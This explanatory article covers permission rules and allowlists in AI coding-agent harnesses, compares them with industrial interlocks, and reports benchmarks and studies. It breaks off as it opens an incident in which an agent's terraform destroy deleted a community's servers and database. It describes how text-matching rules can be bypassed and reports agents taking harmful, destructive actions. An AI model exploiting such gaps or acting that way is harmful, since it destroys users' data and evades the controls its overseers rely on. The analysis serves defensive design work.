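# Command allowlists and what an AI agent's commands actually do

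## How agents get permission to run commands

A command allowlist is a list of text patterns for the commands that an AI agent may run without first asking a person. Many coding agents come with one, usually alongside patterns for commands the agent must never run and commands that need a person's approval every time. All of these patterns describe the text of a command, but its effects on files, accounts and remote systems also depend on other things.

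An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and carries on until a task is done. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, sends the model its input, finds the requested actions in its output, carries them out and returns the results. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven such systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Product names often refer to the harness alone. Anthropic, for example, defines Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The harness of Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system in the study, is about 100 lines of Python that run a loop around a single tool, whereas Claude Code has 43 tools.

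### From "run the tests" to a running process

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code in the folder of a JavaScript project and types "run the tests". The harness sends that message to the model together with descriptions of the available tools, one of which, Bash, runs command lines. The model's output contains a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Simplified, it looks like this:

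```json
{
  "tool": "Bash",
  "command": "npm test",
  "description": "Run the test suite"
}
```

So far nothing has happened on the developer's machine. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". The harness decides whether to carry out the request, and it first checks the call against its permission rules. If no rule settles the matter, Claude Code in its Manual mode shows the developer the description and the command and asks whether to proceed. The developer can approve the command once, refuse it, approve it and skip the question in future for anything matching `npm test *`, or switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the developer.

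Once the developer agrees, the harness starts a shell and passes it the text `npm test`. A shell is a program that reads a line of command text, rewrites and splits it, and starts other programs. The shell finds npm, the usual package installer and script runner for JavaScript, and starts it with the single argument `test`. npm looks in the project's `package.json` file for the command that the project's developers stored under the name "test", and starts that command. The tests start running only at this step. Unless something else confines it, the test process has the developer's own access to files and the network. According to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, the guide to permissions in its Copilot CLI agent, a shell command "can do anything your user account can do".

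The harness sends whatever the process prints to the model, which may then call a tool to open the file with the failing test. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* points out that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Few people would read hundreds of approval questions with care, so users answer them in advance by writing rules.

### Deny, ask, allow

A permission rule is a pattern that the harness checks a tool call against to determine whether to allow it, refuse it or ask a person. The allowlist holds the patterns for calls to allow, and the denylist holds the patterns for calls to refuse.

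Claude Code is a useful example because Anthropic documents its rule matching in detail. A rule consists of a tool's name followed by a pattern, in parentheses, for the tool's input. `Bash(npm test)` matches only the exact command `npm test`. A star matches any text, including spaces, so `Bash(git log *)` matches `git log` with any options. The space before a final star matters. `Bash(ls *)` matches `ls -la` but not the unrelated program `lsof`, while `Bash(ls*)` matches both.

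The words before the first star limit what a rule permits, and it is easy to put the star too early. A sample configuration in the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* contained the allow rule `Bash(git * main)`. The star replaces the subcommand, which determines what git will do, so the rule permits uploading to the main branch as well as harmless commands like viewing its history. Claude Code now warns at startup about allow rules of this form.

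The harness first splits any line that joins several commands, then examines each command as follows.

1. It tries the deny rules. If one matches, the harness refuses the call.
2. It tries the ask rules. If one matches, the harness puts the call to the user.
3. It tries the allow rules. If one matches, the command runs.
4. If nothing has matched, the command still runs when it belongs to a built-in set that Claude Code treats as read-only, such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep`. For everything else the session's permission mode decides, and in Manual mode that means a question.

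The first matching rule in this order applies, even if a later rule is more specific. For example, a deny rule for `aws *` blocks every command that uses `aws`, the command-line client for Amazon's cloud, even if an allow rule permits `aws s3 ls`.

Here is a small set of rules for a project that uses git, a program that records successive versions of a folder. `git commit` records a version on the developer's own machine, and `git push` uploads recorded versions to a shared server.

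```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git commit *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)", "Bash(git *)"]
  }
}
```

Four harmless commands then fare like this in Manual mode:

| Command | What it does | Deciding rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Runs the project's tests | allow `npm test *` | Runs |
| `git commit -m "Fix typo"` | Records a version locally | ask `git commit *` | User decides |
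| `git push --dry-run` | Reports what an upload would send, and sends nothing | deny `git push *` | Refused |
| `npm run lint` | Runs the project's style checker | none | User decides |

The test command is allowed even though nothing follows the word `test`, because a final star with a space before it also matches the bare command when it is the rule's only star. The commit matches both an ask rule and the broad allow rule for `git *`, and the ask rule applies because ask rules are checked first. The harness refuses the dry run, which changes nothing on the server, because the star also matches `--dry-run`, the option that makes the command harmless. Adding an allow rule for exactly `git push --dry-run` would not help, for the same reason as with the Amazon client.

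Rules can sit in several files: the user's own, one that travels with the project, and one that an employer installs. A deny rule in any file overrides an allow rule in any other. Claude Code applies a project's deny rules and ask-first rules immediately, since these only restrict the agent, but it holds back the project's allow rules until the user says they trust the folder. Otherwise a downloaded project could give itself permission to run commands. Joshi lists both principles, checking deny rules first and granting no permissions before trust, among the conditions every harness should meet. When Joshi checked Crewroom, Joshi's own harness, it failed the first of these, which suggests that even the order of the checks takes care to get right.

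### The same rules in other products

Many products use the words deny, ask and allow, but their order of precedence varies. Docker's *Permissions*, which covers the company's own agent, gives the order as deny, allow, ask. Under that order, the broad permission for `git *` would override the rule to ask about commits, and the commit in the table would run without a question. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, the last matching rule wins, according to OpenCode's *Permissions*. Someone who copied the four rules into OpenCode in the order shown, ending with `git *`, would have permitted the push as well. Putting the broad rule first fixes this, but a user accustomed to another product's order could not tell that from the wording of the rules.

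JetBrains' agent, Junie CLI, applies its rules in the opposite order from OpenCode. JetBrains' *Add commands to Action Allowlist* explains that Junie checks rules from top to bottom and uses the first one that matches, and that each rule can only allow a command or ask the user about it. Its example puts a rule that asks about `npm install` above one that allows `npm` commands in general, so installing a package needs approval but running the tests does not. Copilot CLI is simpler, since a deny rule always overrides an allow rule, even when the user has turned on the option to allow everything.

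What an agent may do before the user has written a single rule varies even more:

| Product | Runs without asking | Asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | File reads in the project, built-in read-only commands | Other shell commands, file edits |
| Codex, Auto preset | Reads, edits and commands in the workspace, with the network off | Edits outside the workspace, commands that need the network |
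| Copilot CLI | Searches, file reads, read-only shell commands | Commands that modify the system, file edits, web addresses |
| OpenCode | Nearly everything | Reading `.env` files, which often hold passwords and keys |
| Junie CLI | Actions that Junie does not class as sensitive | Terminal commands, tools from outside servers, other sensitive actions |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can ask for permission so rarely only because it relies on a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system places on what a process and its children can read, write or contact. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers: a sandbox that limits what a command can technically do, and an approval policy that determines when Codex must stop and ask. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of a newer page on permissions, gives the same default. A stricter setting, `untrusted`, made Codex ask before running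 commands that changed anything, even inside the sandbox. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that OpenAI retired this setting in August 2026.

The sandbox also changes what an allow rule does. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a matching command run without asking the user. In Codex, as OpenAI's *Rules* explains, it also lets the command run outside the sandbox, so a careless pattern grants more access. OpenAI has found that a sizable minority of its own staff allow every command that begins with `python`. When several Codex rules match, the most restrictive one applies.

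Other agents vary even more than these five products. Barbaste and colleagues, who read the source code of releases from July 2026, report that one agent, Pi, runs its built-in tools unconditionally with the user's full access. Pi's developers defend this in their documentation, arguing that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Mini-SWE-Agent by default limits only how long a run may last and how much it may cost. Hermes, one of the largest systems in the study, has twelve patterns for catastrophes such as reformatting a disk, and these still apply after the user has switched approvals off. Defaults also change quickly, so any comparison like the table above soon goes out of date. In the July release, OpenCode still asked before touching files outside the project, but according to its current documentation, it now allows that by default.

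### Removing a tool, matching a text, instructing the model

In Claude Code, the deny rule `Bash(rm *)` leaves the shell available but blocks calls whose text matches the pattern (`rm` is the standard command for deleting files). The deny rule `Bash` removes the whole tool, so the harness no longer offers it to the model and no command can run through it. Copilot CLI has one option that excludes tools from the set the model can choose from, and another that denies permission for a tool or for particular commands. GitHub gives efficiency as one reason for excluding a tool, since the model then doesn't waste steps on calls that the harness would refuse.

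Removing a tool is the firmer of the two measures because it does not depend on anyone having foreseen the wording of a command. But it also blocks useful work, since an agent without a shell cannot run the tests. Removing one tool may also leave other routes to the same effect. For example, if Claude Code loses its tool for fetching web pages but keeps the shell, it can still reach the network through shell commands.

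Users can also tell an agent what not to do. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file named `CLAUDE.md`, where a developer might write that the agent must never upload anything. This instruction becomes part of the model's input and affects which calls the model is likely to produce, but it does not change which calls the harness allows. Anthropic's documentation states that the harness, not the model, enforces permission rules. If the model produces a call that uploads something anyway, only a rule, a person or a sandbox can stop it. Barbaste and colleagues compared releases of eight harnesses three months apart and found that developers were moving policy from written instructions into configuration, where software can apply it.

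The instruction has one advantage. "Never upload anything" describes the result the developer wants to avoid, so it covers uploads by any program, however the command is written. The rule `git push *` only matches the text of a command. It blocked a dry run that would have uploaded nothing, and Anthropic warns that it misses the same program when the model invokes it in a different form, so a text rule of this kind "isn't a security boundary around the program". Docker similarly warns that its own permissions help against accidents, but that nobody should rely on them to contain an agent they do not trust.

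Even `npm test`, the most harmless-looking command in the table, can do different things on different runs. The harness approved it by matching its text against a pattern, but the command runs whatever `package.json` lists under "test" at that moment. If a colleague or the agent itself edits that entry, the same rule will approve the same text, and something else will run. The developer who wrote the rule cared about the effects on files, data and other people's systems, but the harness could check only the command's text. It is unclear how far checking the text can substitute for checking the effects.

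## What an industrial interlock does, and how far permission rules resemble one

Factory machines also separate a request from its execution. The start button on a metal press only sends a signal, and other equipment determines whether the motor gets power. If the guard door is open, a device called an interlock keeps the power off, however often the operator presses the button. A permission rule similarly sits between an agent's request and the shell, so people may expect the same kind of protection from it.

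ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, defines an interlock as a mechanical, electrical or other device that prevents hazardous machine functions from operating "under specified conditions", generally while a guard is not closed. So each interlock blocks a particular hazardous function when the equipment is in a particular condition.

Several other safety measures do part of this job. A guard is a barrier, but the machine will still run if someone removes it. A written procedure works only if people read and follow it. An emergency stop cuts the power, but only after somebody has noticed the danger and reached the button. An alarm leaves the response to a person. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a chemical plant with 22 alarms that alert people and 11 interlocks, which are independent protective functions that act on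 the plant automatically when a specified hazardous condition arises. An agent's harness has rough counterparts to most of these measures. The instruction file is like a written procedure, and the key that interrupts a running agent is like an emergency stop.

### A door switch, a light curtain and a railway junction

On a press with a guard door, a cam or metal tongue on the door operates a switch, and the control system lets the press run only while the switch indicates that the door is closed. If someone opens the door during a stroke, the control system sends a stop command. Closing the door again should not restart the press by itself. For machines that take a while to stop, ISO describes a lock that holds the door shut until the danger has passed.

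A switch's contacts can weld together or its spring can break, and either fault could leave the circuit closed with the door open. ISO addresses this with a design it calls direct opening action, in which the door's movement forces the contacts apart through rigid parts instead of a spring. A broken wire also opens the circuit, so the press stops. But if the tongue snaps off inside the switch, the door can open without moving the contacts. Designers guard against such faults with a second switch and automatic monitoring, a diagnostic function that triggers a safe reaction when a component can no longer do its job.

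A light curtain guards the opening of a press with a row of light beams instead of a door. The press can close only while every beam reaches its receiver. A hand in the opening interrupts a beam and stops the stroke. A dead lamp, a cut cable or a dirty lens also stops it, because the receiver gets no light. These faults interrupt production but don't injure anyone. The dangerous fault is an output stuck on "clear", which is why these devices test themselves and have duplicate output channels. The curtain can't physically hold anyone back, so it also has to stand far enough from the press for the machine to stop before a hand arrives. If the brakes wear, the press takes longer to stop and can injure the operator even when the curtain works perfectly.

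A railway interlocking lets a signaller clear a signal only if the points, the movable rails at a junction, lie correctly for the route and no conflicting route is set. In nineteenth-century signal boxes, a grid of steel bars blocked any lever that conflicted with the position of another. The bars checked only the levers' positions, which was reasonable while rods and wires connected the levers directly to the rails. Later, when compressed air and electric motors moved the points, pulling a lever did little more than request a movement. Engineers therefore added a return signal, and the interlocking released the next lever only after this signal confirmed that the points had moved.

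Modern junctions also detect trains. In a common arrangement, a weak current through the rails holds a relay closed. A train's axles short-circuit the current, which opens the relay and keeps the signal at danger. A broken rail or a dead battery also opens the relay. Once a train has a clear signal, the points ahead of it stay locked until it has passed, or until the signaller has withdrawn the signal and the train has had time to stop.

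### Permission rules against the same standard

Industrial interlocks are trustworthy because they measure the condition that makes an action dangerous, cover a short list of hazards that someone has analysed, default to a safe state when they fail, and act regardless of what the operator wants. A permission rule has some of these properties. The table compares a door switch with the allow rule `Bash(npm test *)`.

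| | Door switch on a press | Allow rule for `npm test` |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Position of the door | Text of the tool call |
| Source of the input | The door itself | The model that wants to run the command |
| Time of the check | Before the start and throughout the run | Once, before the command starts |
| Hazard covered | Contact with the parts behind that door | None in particular |
| Result when the input is missing or unfamiliar | The press stops | The next rule or the default decides |

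Permission rules most resemble an interlock in their independence from the model. The same command text gets the same verdict, even if the model has misunderstood the task or is following instructions planted in a web page. This also makes a rule easy to test, since a developer can check a list of commands against it and know the results will be the same tomorrow.

Permission rules resemble interlocks only in the verdict they give, not in what they check. A press interlock built like a permission rule would check which button the operator had pressed, but not whether the door was closed. The effect of `npm test` depends on `package.json` and the test programs, and the effect of an upload might depend on which account is logged in and who relies on the server. None of this is in the text of the command. In an experiment on industrial controllers, researchers paired the same command with a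 safe state and a harmful one.

A complete list of hazards is even harder to make for a coding agent. An engineer assessing the risks of a press can go through each possibility, such as crushing, cutting or an unexpected start. ISO's standard belongs to a family in which standards for particular machines or groups of machines set detailed requirements and take precedence over the general rules. Even the simulated chemical plant, whose model has 113 variables, uses only eleven protective functions. A shell, however, can start any program on the computer, and a coding agent writes new ones. Among the agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied, the nearest thing to a hazard list is Hermes' set of twelve patterns for catastrophic commands. But each pattern describes one way of writing such a command, and a command that nobody thought to include could still erase a disk.

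Whether a rule fails safely depends on whether it is in an allowlist or a deny list. If a command does not match an allowlist, Claude Code in Manual mode asks the user, much as a light curtain with a dead lamp stops the press. If a typo keeps a deny rule from matching, the call moves on to the next check, and the user gets no sign that anything is wrong. In a product like OpenCode, which runs nearly everything by default, the command then runs.

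The safe state is not always obvious. A machine guard that protects people has to stay locked during a power failure because the parts behind it may still be moving, according to the trade magazine Drives and Controls. But somebody could be inside, so ISO also provides for an escape release. Refusing a command is usually harmless, but an agent that is allowed to stop a server and not to start it again can do damage when the rules block the restart. Rules applied to one command at a time cannot track whether a task is half finished.

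### The Therac-25

The best-known case of an interlock's removal is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays made from an electron beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position, a beam far too strong for direct treatment could reach the patient.

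*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the history of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, from lawsuits and regulators' files. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, and its computer only added convenience to hardware that could work alone. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, relied more on software for safety and chose not to duplicate all the hardware protection. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. AECL installed eleven machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and some of them died.

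The older Therac-20 provides something close to a controlled comparison. Leveson and Turner found that it had the same software error implicated in the deaths of two patients in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences and no injuries resulted. Nobody recognised the error in the Therac-20 until after the accidents with the newer machine, so the interlocks had been protecting patients from an unknown fault.

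AECL first tried to fix individual faults. It blamed an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, on a small position switch, modified the switch, and claimed the machine was now five orders of magnitude safer. More overdoses followed. In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective and demanded a hardware interlock to confirm the turntable's position before the beam came on. AECL's own plan included a separate circuit to detect unsafe radiation levels and cut the beam after a single pulse. An FDA official wrote that year that the agency could not be certain it had found every dangerous software problem, but was confident that the added safety features would prevent another catastrophe. An interlock makes such confidence possible because its designers don't have to foresee every way the rest of the system could fail.

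Leveson and Turner advise against removing standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control, and against making software solely responsible for safety. They also warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on a single cause, since poor testing, thin documentation and AECL's slow response to complaints all contributed. Applying the lesson to agents therefore takes some care. The Therac-25's software checked the machine's state before turning on the beam, which is more than a permission rule does. But the same software also set up the treatment and controlled the beam, so one error could break both the action and the check.

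A harness has the advantage of being separate from the model, but it is still one program that interprets the command, checks the rules and starts the process. Joshi's own harness ran its checks in the wrong order. When that happens, a user without a sandbox has nothing else to stop the command. Other fields also rely on one program in this way. In *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, Leveson found that software still often replaced hardware interlocks in aircraft, medical devices and nuclear power plants, and often controlled the ones that remained.

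### When operators defeat the interlock

An interlock acts independently of the operator only as long as the operator doesn't tamper with it. An ISO standard defines defeating an interlock as making it inoperative or bypassing it, by hand or with readily available objects such as coins, adhesive tape, string and screwdrivers. One chapter of the standard covers ways to design machines so that operators have less reason to defeat the interlocks.

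German accident insurers wanted to know how often people defeat the safety devices on machines. The metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 companies, too many to inspect, so Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues used two questionnaires for *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), a report published by the insurers' federation HVBG. One asked people for their general impression of the problem and drew 940 replies, about two thirds of them from safety inspectors or company safety specialists. The other recorded the details of 202 machines on which inspectors had found a defeated device or staff had pointed one out.

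The 940 respondents estimated that operators had defeated almost 37% of protective devices, permanently or for a time. Company safety specialists, who presumably knew their own machines best, estimated just under a third. The announcement by DGUV, the insurers' present umbrella organisation, applies the 37% to machines rather than devices. The 202 detailed cases cannot supply a rate, since they all involved a defeated device, but they are more useful for explaining why people defeat them.

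More than half of the machines (58%) dated from 1995 or later, so old machinery was not to blame. Defeating the protective devices took no great effort in about three quarters of the cases. Operators most often did it to work faster or to see what the tool was doing. Among machines with a device defeated for automatic running or for setting up, about 30 to 40% offered no safe way to do the job with the protection in place. Operators rated the danger at 2.5 on a six-point scale, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. In ten cases, the manufacturer had supplied the means of defeating its own device.

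DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a follow-up survey between 2020 and 2022, drew 839 replies from many industries. Respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines ran with defeated safeguards at least some of the time, and that 10% of all machines did so permanently. This suggests an improvement on 2006, and most respondents thought things had improved, but the two surveys estimated different quantities in different mixes of industry, and the newer figure for wood and metal companies was 39.6%. The newer survey's comparison between devices is more informative. About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors, compared with 15% for light barriers and similar devices, which get in the way less.

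Developers are tempted to bypass permission rules in the same way, and can do so more easily. An operator who tapes down a switch knows that this is tampering, but a developer who tires of approval questions can choose not to see them again, which the product offers as a normal feature. A rule that lets every `python` command run, which OpenAI found among a sizable minority of its staff, disables the check just as tape on a switch does. Someone may also widen a rule to get past one problem and then forget about it. In the German cases, when operators had defeated a device for a particular task, they left it defeated for automatic running more than two thirds of the time.

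Managers seem to matter as well. In companies whose managers tolerated the defeat of safeguards in at least some circumstances, DGUV found safeguards defeated on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. This is a correlation between two sets of impressions, so it doesn't show which caused which. Still, it suggests that strict rules are unlikely to stay strict if the employer who installs them then complains about slow work.

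### Agents that operate real instruments

Some agents now control machinery that has interlocks of its own. The Advanced Photon Source at Argonne National Laboratory produces intense X-rays for experiments, and its staff have connected agents to several of its instruments. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on that experience in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* to recommend treating an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". A prompt can describe an instrument's limits, but the model may misapply them, so something other than the model has to enforce them.

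The checks on an agent's commands should run as close to the hardware as possible. Du and colleagues want the instrument's firmware or control software to limit travel, speed and exposure, block forbidden combinations of instrument states, and run the interlocks on shutters and detectors. Where that is impossible, ordinary deterministic code in the agent's tools should do this. A request outside the limits should fail before it reaches the hardware, and a human operator must be able to override the agent immediately.

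Allowlists have a place in this scheme, but they list instrument variables rather than commands. A gateway between the agent's computer and the control system can expose only chosen variables, make them read-only by default, and accept changes only to the channels a task needs. The restriction holds whichever harness or script sends the request, and the agent cannot lift it by changing its own code. Du and colleagues also prefer to give the agent a single tool for acquiring an image rather than separate commands for motors, shutters and detectors. With fewer, larger actions, people can work out in advance what each may do to the instrument.

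Two clients can still interfere with each other even if both have permission. An agent might move a sample stage while a scientist is using it from another screen, and a check inside the agent's harness would not detect the scientist's activity. The guidance therefore calls for a shared lock that every program must hold before it moves the instrument. This is close to how a railway interlocking handles conflicting routes. A rule that checks the text of either client's command could not prevent the conflict, because both commands may be ordinary.

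Du and colleagues give recommendations from practice and do not measure how many accidents these recommendations prevent. Vyas and Mercangöz tested agents that responded to faults in a simulated chemical plant. Across 20 scenarios, they compared several ways of checking each action before it reached the plant. The agents could never bypass the plant's eleven protective functions, so the comparison measured how often the plant had to stop. With Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of four language models, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios when the only check was whether it could execute the action. Deterministic checks of the evidence for an action, the agent's authority and the operating constraints reduced this to 7. A language model acting as judge raised it to 15. Llama 3.2 3B is far weaker than the models people now use for agents, so the size of the gain may not carry over to them. In this arrangement,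 as the Argonne guidance recommends, deterministic checks catch some of the agent's mistakes and the interlocks stay out of its reach.

### Interlocks also read only signals

The comparison so far may seem unfair to permission rules, because an interlock can also be a program that compares an input with a rule. Its controller doesn't detect a hand or a train directly. It reads a voltage, and in a modern signalling system a program reads that voltage as a bit. The signal can also be badly wrong. In the Therac-25, the instruments that measured the dose became saturated during an overdose and showed a low dose.

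An interlock and a permission rule get their input in different ways. When a guard door opens, its movement changes the switch. ISO calls the most dependable version of this link direct mechanical action, in which one part's movement "arises inevitably" from another's. The operator who wants the press to start does not supply the signal that the door is closed, except by tampering with the link. With a permission rule, the model that requests a command also writes the text that the rule checks. That text has no such link to the files on disk, so it stays the same when they change, for example when `package.json` is edited.

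Interlock designers also expect signals to go wrong. They work out how each sensor can fail, design the machine to stop when the likely failures occur, and add a second measurement where one is not enough. An interlock can still fail to protect someone, for example when a light curtain trips but worn brakes stop the machine too late. But engineers can study and reduce the mismatch between the signal and the danger.

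A harness could do the same by recording a fingerprint of `package.json` when the user approves `npm test` and asking again if the file changes. That would be a software interlock for one command and one file. It would miss changes to the test programs or the libraries they load, and a developer would have to work out which facts matter for the next command. A sandbox comes closer to an industrial interlock, because the operating system checks what a process tries to open or contact at the moment it tries. A rule that checks only the command uses none of this information, which sometimes determines whether the command is routine or harmful.

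## When the same command is safe in one state and harmful in another

A command's effect is the change it makes to the machine and its connected systems. Git's manual shows the effects of `git reset` in tables that list the state before and after the command, with letters for different versions of a file. In one row, the working folder holds version A, the last recorded version is C, and the user asks for version D. With the option `--hard`, the folder ends up with D and the user loses A. With `--soft`, the folder keeps A. With `--keep`, git aborts the reset. Someone who sees the command but doesn't know which row applies can't tell whether anything will be lost.

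State covers more than files. A command may stop a program, delete a database in a distant data centre or change who can log in to a server. It may also disclose information without changing any files. If an agent prints a file of passwords, the harness sends the output to the model, which often runs on another company's computers. Whether this does harm also depends on the state, because the file may contain real passwords or only placeholders.

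*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives the example of resetting a database, which is routine in development and catastrophic in production. Each of the benchmark's 716 tasks puts a model in an isolated project folder with source code, settings and a git history, and records what changes. A run counts as a violation if a command matches a text pattern for harmful commands written for that task, or if the recorded changes break a general condition, for instance by destroying files. The text patterns work fairly well here because the people who wrote them also built the folder and knew which commands would do damage in it, whereas the author of a permission rule rarely knows that much.

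In some of the benchmark's tasks, the request is reasonable, and only a README file, a comment or a setting shows that carrying it out in this folder would be unsafe. Across all tasks, even the best of 13 models committed harmful violations at a rate above 54%. Every task contains a hazard, so this is not the rate to expect in ordinary work. The strongest models tested, such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also now have successors.

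### Text-identifiable safety

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, define exactly when the text of a command is enough to judge whether it is safe. They study commands that people type in ordinary language to factory controllers. For example, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable when the light curtain is clear but not when something interrupts it.

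Let σ(c, s) be the correct verdict, allow or deny, for command c in state s, and let S be the set of states under consideration. Safety is *text-identifiable* over S if, for every command c and any two states s₁ and s₂ in S,

σ(c, s₁) = σ(c, s₂).

The correct verdict on a command never changes with the state, so a function of the command alone can always compute it.

If safety is not text-identifiable, then at least one command c should be allowed in some state s₁ and denied in another state s₂. A rule that depends only on the command's text gets the same input in both states, so it returns the same verdict in both and is wrong in one of them.

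Guessing does no better on average than always allowing or always denying the command. If the rule allows the command with probability q, it is right in s₁ with probability q and in s₂ with probability 1 − q. The expected number of correct verdicts across the two states is therefore q + (1 − q) = 1 for any q.

Taukoor and colleagues present this limit as already established. It is useful because it applies to any rule that judges a command by its text alone. The rule could be a wildcard pattern, a program that parses shell grammar perfectly, a large language model, or an experienced engineer who sees only the command. A more sophisticated reading can't help if the text is the same in both cases.

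The proof assumes that the rule must either allow or deny the command. A harness can also ask the user, as Claude Code does when an ask rule matches. But this only moves the decision to the user, which helps only if the user knows the state or checks it.

### Fifteen pairs of commands

To test how models handle this limit, Taukoor and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of cases, each combining one command with two machine states that require opposite verdicts. In 12 pairs, the states differ in a single variable. "Switch the heater on" is acceptable when a mixing tank is at 40 °C but not at 92 °C. "Set pump speed to 45 percent" is acceptable only if the pump's door is locked.

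Four language models judged every case under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the text of the command. In the second, they also saw the equipment's rules and permitted ranges, and in the third, the current state was added. Each model judged each case five times, and its most frequent verdict counted. A pair of cases counted as correct only if both verdicts were right, so a model that denied every command scored zero.

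| | Text only | Text and rules | Text, rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Without the state, the two prompts in a pair were identical, so only chance could produce different verdicts. All three successes without the state came from the model giving different answers to the same prompt. The rules didn't help with these pairs, because the model can't apply a temperature limit without being given the temperature.

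Including the state made a correct verdict possible but did not guarantee one. Llama 3.1 8B still denied 94% of the cases and got no pair right. When the researchers swapped the two states in each pair, the verdicts reversed correctly in 14 pairs for Mistral Small, 11 for Qwen, 4 for Mistral 7B and 1 for Llama. So the models that did well were responding to the values in the state, not just to the extra text.

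An ordinary accuracy score would have hidden most of this. The pairs belonged to a larger set of 50 cases, 33 of which called for denial. Given only the text, Mistral Small denied every case and scored 66%, while Mistral 7B allowed every case and scored 34%. Neither model could tell safe cases from unsafe ones, so Mistral 7B would have scored higher on a set of mostly safe cases.

Two models built to filter harmful text had the same difficulty. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on the state of the machine. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands that the researchers had labelled harmless. It had no information about the machine, so it can't have flagged those 12 based on which commands were dangerous at the time.

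A simple program that applied the rules to the state values got all 15 pairs right. The researchers had used the same rules to determine the correct answers, so this shows only that the inputs contained enough information, not that such a program would keep a real machine safe. They also acknowledge that they built the test themselves, that it is small, that the state values were complete and up to date, and that no command ran on real or simulated equipment.

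The four models are also small by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model would probably do better in the last column, but the proof shows that it could not reliably do better in the first two, because both cases in a pair had the same command and the same rules.

### Resetting a folder 200 times

The same limit applies to a coding agent that uses git. The command `git reset --hard origin/main` makes the working folder match the most recently downloaded copy of the project's main version. An agent might run it at the start of each task to begin from the version everyone shares. This is routine unless someone has edited files in the folder and not yet committed them, in which case git overwrites the edits.

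*Reset Demystified*, a chapter of *Pro Git*, calls the `--hard` option of `git reset` "one of the very few cases where Git will actually destroy data". A user can recover committed work through Git's log of earlier positions, but Git has no copy of uncommitted edits.

Suppose an agent runs this command 200 times, and the folder contains someone's uncommitted work during 10 of those runs. The command's text is identical each time, so a rule based only on the text has to treat all 200 runs the same way.

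| Policy | Harmless runs allowed | Harmful runs stopped | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | 190 of 190 | 0 of 10 | 95% | 50% |
| Always deny | 0 of 190 | 10 of 10 | 5% | 50% |
| Check for uncommitted work first | 190 of 190 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |

Always allowing the command is 95% accurate but destroys someone's work ten times. Balanced accuracy averages the share of harmless runs allowed and the share of harmful runs stopped, so always allowing and always blocking both score 50%, the same as flipping a coin.

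A constant policy can still be reasonable. If L is the harm from losing work and r is the harm from a needless refusal, always allowing the command causes a total harm of 10L, and always denying it causes 190r. Denying is therefore better when losing work is more than 19 times as bad as a needless refusal, for example when a loss wipes out an afternoon's work and a refusal is a thirty-second interruption. So a text rule that always denies the command can be sensible on average, even though it gets every harmless run wrong.

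The check in the last row could run `git status`, which lists uncommitted changes, and allow the reset only if the list is empty. A model that reviews commands could make the same distinction if the harness showed it this list. The check would still make some mistakes. It would block a reset when the developer wants to discard the uncommitted changes. It could also allow a harmful reset, because the list normally leaves out files that developers have told git to ignore, and a reset can overwrite one of these if the requested version contains a file with the same name.

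Git can also do the checking itself. `git reset --keep` moves to the requested version but aborts if a file it needs to change has local edits. A user could deny `git reset --hard *` and allow `git reset --keep *`. Both rules match only the command's text, but the second is suitable for many more states because git checks for local edits before changing files.

### The Terraform accident at DataTalks.Club

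In February 2026, an agent ran `terraform destroy` and deleted the servers and database of DataTalks.Club, a community that runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. What the command deleted depended on a file that had been missing an hour earlier.

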